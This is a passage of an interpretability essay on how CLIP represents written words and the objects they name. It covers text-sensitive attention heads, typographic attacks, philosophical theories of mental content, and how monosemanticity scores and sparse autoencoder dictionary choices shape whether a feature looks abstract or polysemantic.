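Some of the evidence suggests that these heads respond to letter shapes. Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with scrambled characters and recalculated the Text Attribution Scores. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in the smallest model (correlation 0.98) and changed moderately in a larger one (0.79), so these heads can be found without legible words. In the smallest model, even a blank strip along the edge of the picture predicted which heads mattered about as well as a strip with words, so some of its "lexical" heads may attend to borders in general. In the larger model, blank strips and other strips without text predicted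 much less.

The entries inside the heads are more selective than the heads themselves. Liu and colleagues printed a hundred words on a set of pictures. For 69% of the text-sensitive entries in the smallest model's last layer, a single word appeared on at least half of the ten images that activated the entry most. A head can therefore respond to almost any script while its entries distinguish one word from another. But an entry that responds most to "spider" could be tracking the word's spelling or the animal it names, and the experiment included no synonyms or similar spellings that would show which.

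CLIP can still read to some extent without the heads. *Dyslexify* tested its altered models on photographs of single words, with a list of typed words to choose from. On the shorter lists, accuracy fell from 56% to 25% for the smallest model and from 75% to 54% for the largest. These tests again measure whether CLIP can match a written word with the same word typed, which it can do from spelling alone. Liu and colleagues leave the loss of reading in their own models to future work.

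The typographic attacks in these studies have the same limitation, since most of the misleading words are names of categories on the list. CLIP can answer "iPod" to a note that reads "iPod" just by matching the spelling, but it needs some link in meaning to answer "waste container" to the word "trash". If suppression worked against the note but failed against "trash", it would have removed the spelling and left the meaning. It seems more likely that the class token gets both from the same heads, in which case suppression should weaken both attacks.

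Researchers could check this by running the nearest-neighbour test of Gjølbye and colleagues before and after suppressing the heads, and seeing whether synonyms and similar spellings both become rarer among a word's neighbours. If only similar spellings became rarer, the heads would mainly have been carrying information about letters, and CLIP would still have another way to get from a written word to its meaning.

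## Polysemantic or abstract: what a word-and-object feature represents

Some of CLIP's features respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI presented the Spider-Man neuron as a case of abstraction, but a critic could call it polysemantic because it responds to both spiders and the word "spider". The two sides can agree on which images activate the neuron and still disagree about whether a spider and its written name are unrelated, as the definition of "polysemantic" requires. The answer depends on the standard used to judge relatedness.

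The animal and the word look nothing alike, but they are closely related in meaning. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025), which searches a large CLIP model for unexpected features, lists a component that responds to the letter O and the digit 0, which share a shape but not a meaning. If we go by appearance, that component responds to one thing and the Spider-Man neuron to several, but if we go by meaning, it is the other way round.

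### A cat or a car

Goh and colleagues had faced a similar question with Inception v1, the older image classifier. One of its neurons responds to cars and to cats' heads. It might detect something that both contain, since headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. They tested this with feature visualization, in which a program changes an image step by step to raise a neuron's output. If the neuron detected only pairs of shiny round shapes, the program should have produced just those. Instead, the results included a complete cat's head with whiskers, and the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron detects "a cat or a car".

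An ordinary visualization of such a neuron may show only one of the things it responds to, or a meaningless blend. For CLIP, the researchers therefore steered the process towards a theme, such as text or faces. They trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to recognise images with that theme, and then looked for the image x that maximised

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

g(x) is the lower layers' activations, and f computes the neuron's output from them. ∇f shows which of those activations would raise the output, w holds the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards an image for activating the neuron, and the second rewards it for doing so through activity typical of the theme. This method can reveal how a neuron responds to text. But the researchers choose the themes, so finding a "text" side and a "nature" side doesn't show that the neuron's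 responses naturally divide into those two groups.

The Spider-Man neuron would probably fail the test that the car-and-cat neuron failed. Steering its visualization towards text should produce letters, and steering it towards nature should produce spiders, with no visible part in common. So the test can show that two things activate a neuron without looking alike, but to call the neuron polysemantic, we must also judge that they aren't related in some other way.

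Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. They found 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, although each of the things they responded to made sense by itself, and 6% were neither. The researchers counted a word and the thing it names as related. Someone who required the images to look alike would have to move some, perhaps many, of the "interpretable" neurons into the polysemantic group.

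They also found neurons they called conjoined. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group overlap in spelling, and each neuron also responds to other things connected with those words. The researchers had not ruled out coincidence, but they suggested that CLIP may have confused the words early in training and kept the shared neuron, or that it may still confuse them in some conditions, such as very large type. Sharing might also be an efficient way to fit many features into a limited number of neurons, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis.

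It is better to ask whether a connection explains the neuron's responses than whether one exists, since someone can find a connection even in these cases. The Philippines, for example, are named after Philip, a sixteenth-century king of Spain, but that is unlikely to be why CLIP has the neuron. Similar spelling would explain it just as well, and would also account for the actors and velociraptors. The link between spiders and the word "spider" meets this standard more easily, because captions about spiders accompany pictures of both.

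### Thinking of a spider when there is none

Philosophers have a version of this problem for thoughts. According to a simple causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes states of that type. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in someone, and a fox in bad light sometimes causes it too. When the fox causes it, the person seems to have mistaken the fox for a dog. But on the simple theory the state represents "a dog or a fox", so it is accurate. The theory makes mistakes impossible, because anything that causes the state is part of what it represents.

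According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984 as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). He returned to it in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*.

The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Mick's talk caused Scott's thought, but Scott hasn't mistaken the talk for a cat. His thought is about cats, not about "cats or talk of dogs".

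Scott's case is closer to the written word than the fox case is. A person who reads "spider" on a poster thinks of spiders, but is mistaken only if they also come to believe that one is there. So a feature that responds to both spiders and the word could mean "a spider is here", in which case it is wrong about every poster. It could also mean "a spider or the word", or it could represent spiders in both cases without implying that one is present.

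Philosophers developed these theories for thoughts, but we can apply them to CLIP without assuming that it has thoughts. They are useful because we can't call a neuron's response a false alarm until we have decided what would make it accurate.

### Three meanings for an iPod feature

Suppose that CLIP has a feature that responds to iPods and to the written word "iPod", and that OpenAI's labelled apple activates it strongly.

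| What the feature means | True of the labelled apple? | Reasonable? | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An iPod is present" | No | Not with the apple in plain view | Abstract, but sometimes wrong |
| "The topic is iPods" | Yes, loosely | Yes | Abstract |
| "An iPod or the word" | Yes | Yes, if CLIP can read the word | Polysemantic, if a thing and its name count as unrelated |

If the feature means "an iPod is present", photographs of iPods and the written name are both evidence of the same thing. A misleading label then causes a false alarm but doesn't give the feature a second meaning, just as mistaking a fox for a dog doesn't add foxes to the meaning of "dog". Even if a strong response to the label is unreasonable when the apple is in plain view, a single feature may receive only some of the evidence. Its response does no harm if later steps give enough weight to the fruit.

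"The topic is iPods" is loosely true of the labelled apple, since iPods are at least part of the joke, though someone could object that the photograph is really about fooling an image classifier. Reading the feature this way also helps explain why a written name can activate a neuron more strongly than a photograph. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The highest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while the medium ones seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. They suggested that flags are rare but provide strong evidence of a region, while any picture of people provides weak evidence. A country's name is good evidence of what a picture is about, even if the picture shows nothing of the country.

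The safest description of the feature is "an iPod or the word", because it is true whenever either appears, but it explains very little. CLIP has a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". We could say that it represents "yellow, or one of these three words", and extend the list whenever we find another word that activates it. But describing it in terms of yellow things would explain why it responds to "banana" and help us to predict which other words activate it, whereas the list would do neither.

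### What training selected

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but it represents temperature because the thermometer's function is to measure temperature. A state in an animal's brain can get such a function from evolution or learning, and it seems fair to say that CLIP's features can get theirs from training.

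CLIP's training favours "the topic is iPods" over "an iPod is present", because captions seldom distinguish the device from its written name.

Dretske's strict definition of indication is even harder to reconcile with "an iPod is present". It requires that, in the relevant conditions, the state never occurs without the thing it indicates. In his example, a doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring it. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, it no longer does. The word "iPod" surely appeared on the web without an iPod while CLIP was learning, for example in headlines. So although CLIP had no reason to expect the misleading note that OpenAI's researchers added, they were not the first to separate the word from the object.

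It is harder to use this approach to decide whether the feature represents "the topic is iPods" or "an iPod or the word". Dretske discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down towards mud without oxygen. The magnets' function could be to indicate magnetic north or the lack of oxygen. The two went together in the bacteria's environment, so selection for one was also selection for the other. A picture with the word "iPod" in it is usually at least partly about iPods, so CLIP's training has the same ambiguity.

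Pictures that contain the word "iPod" but are about something else could help to resolve the question. In a screenshot of a long price list, for example, "iPod" may be one word among hundreds, and the caption may not mention it. A feature that responds to any legible "iPod" should respond there too, while one that tracks the topic should respond only weakly. The word would need to be as large and clear as in the pictures where it is the topic, or the response might be weak only because CLIP couldn't read it.

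### What later steps do with the feature

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, looks at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. *Teleosemantics* uses monkeys' alarm calls as an example. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. On Millikan's account, a call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. So the leopard call means there is a leopard, even if a monkey sometimes makes it for another reason.

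For the features in CLIP's image encoder, the main consumer is the final comparison with captions. Goh and colleagues approximated this comparison as

score = xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

where x lists the outputs of the neurons just before the end of the image encoder, t represents the caption, and W is a matrix of weights. The formula lets researchers choose one neuron and search for the text whose score it raises most. For a neuron that responds to happy faces and to words such as "joy", the texts they selected included "love a smile like this". CLIP uses this neuron to match pictures with captions about happiness, which fits the idea of a topic.

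Researchers could use the same method to help test an iPod feature, by measuring how much it adds to the scores of "a photo of an iPod" and "the word iPod on a piece of paper". If it added about the same to both, CLIP would be using it to represent the topic of iPods. If it added much more to the caption about the device, the case that it represents "an iPod is present" would be stronger.

One problem with looking at consumers is that many captions use the same neuron, some in surprising ways. A neuron for prisons helps CLIP match captions about feeling persecuted, and one for the years 2000 to 2012 helps with captions about feeling embarrassed. If every use counted, most neurons would have very long and strange meanings. Millikan avoids some of this by counting only the uses that explain why the consumers have been successful, but it isn't easy to say which uses those are in CLIP.

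People can also add new consumers of a neuron's output, such as OpenAI's linear probe. The finance neuron's response to dollar signs is a false alarm for the probe but correct for matching captions, so on this view the neuron's meaning depends partly on something outside CLIP. Similarly, a column of mercury measures temperature in a thermometer and pressure in a barometer.

### What interventions change

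Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem is to ask which causes depend on which. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause them if foxes didn't. The thoughts are therefore about dogs.

Two experiments on CLIP suggest how this test might turn out. CLIP still recognized objects when researchers switched off its reading heads, and it could still read in the "learn to spell" projection, which kept almost no information about objects. If the iPod feature's responses to the word and the device are equally independent, Fodor's test gives no reason to call the device the feature's real meaning and the word a mistake. Both experiments tested CLIP as a whole, though, and a single feature could behave differently.

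Another approach is to change a feature's activation and observe the effect on the model's output. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder and attached it to LLaVA, a generative model built on CLIP. They gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a feature that responded to pencils, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they reduced the activation of a knife feature for a picture of a chopping board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out.

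They also asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed, while activating 1,000 entries one at a time. They scored each answer by using CLIP to compare it with the 16 images that most activated the entry. The average similarity was 0.212 without the intervention and 0.259 with it. For comparison, names of ImageNet categories scored 0.283 with a matching image and 0.185 with a random one. Activating the entries changes what LLaVA says an image shows, so LLaVA seems to treat at least some of them as signs that something is present.

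However, "pencil" would be the natural one-word answer whether LLaVA treated the entry as representing a pencil, the topic of pencils or the written word. A more informative experiment would be to activate an entry that responds to both pencils and the word, again with a white image, and ask LLaVA whether the image contains a pencil, the word "pencil", both or neither. The result would only show how LLaVA uses the entry, and CLIP might use it differently when comparing images with captions.

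Together, the three approaches support "the topic is iPods" as the best description of such a feature within CLIP, because it fits both CLIP's training and its main use. "An iPod is present" is the better description when another system uses the feature to name objects. "An iPod or the word" is hard to rule out, but there is little reason to prefer it unless the feature's responses to the object and the word turn out to be unrelated.

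### Who decides whether two images are alike

Researchers who study thousands of features can't discuss each one in this way, so they use automatic scores. Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, which resembles the Clarity Score but gives more weight to images that activate the feature strongly. They rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If a(n) is the rescaled activation for image n, and s(n, m) is the similarity of images n and m, the score is the weighted average

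MS = [sum of a(n)·a(m)·s(n, m) over all n ≠ m] / [sum of a(n)·a(m) over all n ≠ m]

(Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But a feature that is inactive for most images would then score close to 0, and they report scores as high as 1.)

Pach and colleagues take the similarities from a second image encoder. They use DINOv2 in most of the paper and also a small CLIP model in the appendix. The choice of encoder matters a great deal for a feature that responds to both an object and its name.

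Suppose a feature responds equally to five photographs of spiders and five images of the word "spider", and to nothing else. The ten images make 45 pairs, of which 20 match (two photographs or two words) and 25 are mixed. If an encoder gives the matching pairs a similarity of 0.8 and the mixed pairs 0.1, the score is (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.1)/45, or 0.41. If another encoder also gives the matching pairs 0.8 but gives the mixed pairs 0.6, the score is 0.69, even though the feature and the images are the same.

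With the first encoder, a feature for five cats and five cars could also score 0.41, so the score wouldn't distinguish a possible case of abstraction from a clear case of polysemanticity. With either encoder, a feature that responded only to the photographs would score 0.8. Responding to the written word as well would lower the score unless, under the encoder, the word is as similar to the photographs as they are to each other.

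DINOv2, trained without captions, has had little chance to learn that a spider and its name belong together, although some large models trained this way do learn relations between words. CLIP has had that chance, but it is hardly neutral either, because we would be using its own measure of similarity to decide whether its features make sense. That measure may not even favour the abstract feature, since CLIP could rate a photograph and a written name as quite different. Teker and colleagues found that adding the form of a word to an image changed CLIP's vectors more, on average, than adding colour to the word, so writing itself has a strong effect.

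Pach and colleagues checked their score against people's judgements. For 1,000 pairs of features, they showed people the 16 images that most activated each feature and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". People nearly always agreed with the score when the two features' scores were far apart, but only 56% of the time when they differed by less than 0.1. This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity, but weaker evidence about abstraction. People were asked how the images look, and someone could reasonably answer that a photograph and a word don't look similar.

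The score also tends to be lower for broader categories. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals. It arranges its entries in nested groups, with sizes chosen to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. The average score rose from 0.06 for the first group, which has to capture the broadest differences, to 0.24 for the last. A feature for all birds has more varied images than a feature for ducks, but it is no less coherent.

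CLIP's original neurons did very badly on this score. In the large model's last layer they averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge, compared with up to 0.23 for the autoencoders' entries. With CLIP as the judge, the figures were 0.48 and 0.62. A random selection of images would also score about 0.48, since *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the average similarity of ImageNet images at 0.485 when CLIP is the judge. These results seem to contradict Goh and colleagues, who could interpret most of the neurons in their sample, though that sample came from a different CLIP model.

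The rescaling may explain why. An autoencoder's entry is exactly 0 for most images, so those images don't affect the score. An ordinary neuron gives every image some value, and an unremarkable image might end up at 0.4. If 50 of 50,000 images reach 1 and the rest are at 0.4, the pairs among those 50 make up only about six millionths of the total weight. Even if all 50 showed Spider-Man, the score would hardly change. The original neurons score low mainly because they are never switched off, so their low scores don't show that they are polysemantic.

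### One feature or two

A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can divide one feature into several narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. A simple model shows how this could happen to a feature that responds to both an object and its name.

Suppose that CLIP represents 1,000 subjects, each by its own direction, and uses one more direction for form, with all the directions at right angles. A photograph of a spider has the value 3 for "spider" and 1 for form. The written word has 3 for "spider" and −1 for form. Two dictionaries can reproduce these activations perfectly:

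| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,000 subjects, "photograph", "writing" | 1,000 photographed subjects, 1,000 written subjects |
| Size | 1,002 | 2,000 |
| Photograph of a spider | 3 × spider + 1 × photograph | 3.16 × photographed spider |
| Written word "spider" | 3 × spider + 1 × writing | 3.16 × written spider |
| Total strength for each image | 4 | 3.16 |

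An autoencoder is trained to use few active entries with a low total strength, so it will learn the larger dictionary if it has room. With the smaller dictionary, a researcher finds a spider entry that responds equally to the animal and the word, and can argue about whether it is abstract or polysemantic. The larger dictionary has no such entry, even though CLIP itself is the same in both cases.

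The monosemanticity scores of real dictionaries also depend on their settings. In experiments by Pach and colleagues, the highest score of any entry reached 1.00 in the largest dictionaries, which had 64 times as many entries as the layer had neurons, while the average score first rose with size and then fell. The number of entries allowed per image had an even clearer effect. In the last layer, the average score was 0.37 with one entry and 0.07 with fifty. But the autoencoder reproduced 31% of the variation in CLIP's activations with one entry, compared with 75% with fifty. So a researcher can make CLIP's features look more monosemantic by allowing fewer entries per image, but the dictionary then describes CLIP less faithfully.

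Pach and colleagues also checked whether different entries represent the same concept, by comparing the 16 images that activate each entry most. Only 20 of about 75 million pairs of entries shared more than half of their images, so the dictionary contains few duplicates. But this comparison wouldn't reveal a split between a thing and its name. If one entry's images were photographs of spiders and another's were images of the word, the comparison would treat the two entries as unrelated.

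The design of a dictionary can determine whether it has word-and-object features. Liu and colleagues, who gave each attention head its own dictionary, report that a head's entries are overwhelmingly of one type, either for writing or for objects. They argue that sharing a dictionary across several heads makes features more polysemantic. But if one head outputs the word "spider" and another outputs the look of the animal, separate dictionaries cannot contain an entry for both. So while the specialisation of heads is a finding about CLIP, the absence of entries that combine their outputs is partly a result of the method, and later steps in CLIP may well combine them.

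Qin and colleagues trained a CLIP model to produce sparse vectors itself, without a separate dictionary. They forbade negative values and increased the vectors' length to 55,296 numbers, of which fewer than 1% were nonzero on average. The model classified images about as well as an ordinary one. Its features for dogs and cats respond most strongly to a mixture of photographs, logos and written words. Because these features are the model's own output, they are the most direct evidence that features for both a thing and its name are not just a product of dictionaries.

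Even so, the number of features was partly the researchers' choice. They made the vectors as long as their hardware's memory allowed, and longer vectors might have had room for separate features for dogs and for the word "dog". They also mention an earlier study that trained autoencoders on the vectors of existing CLIP models and found that most features were active only for images or only for text. That study doesn't contradict the dog and cat features, because its text was typed captions and not writing in pictures, but it is another sign that the method affects how much the features combine.

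So whether CLIP has one spider feature or two depends largely on the dictionary, or on how many numbers the designers allowed, but other facts don't depend on these choices. In the simple model, the entries for photographed and written spiders have a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both consist mostly of the spider direction. If a small dictionary had combined cats and cars in one entry, a larger one would split that too, but the two new entries would be at right angles. In both cases one entry becomes two, and only the similarity between the new entries shows that the spider entries still have something in common.

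A researcher who finds separate dictionary entries for a thing and its name could therefore measure the angle between their directions and test whether they raise the scores of the same captions. If the directions are close and the effects similar, CLIP treats the two as versions of one subject, even though the dictionary separates them. If they share only a neuron, that neuron is polysemantic. Some cases will fall in between, and no dictionary provides a threshold for how much similarity is enough. But the angle and the effects on captions are at least properties of CLIP, and researchers could measure them for spiders, iPods and piggy banks.
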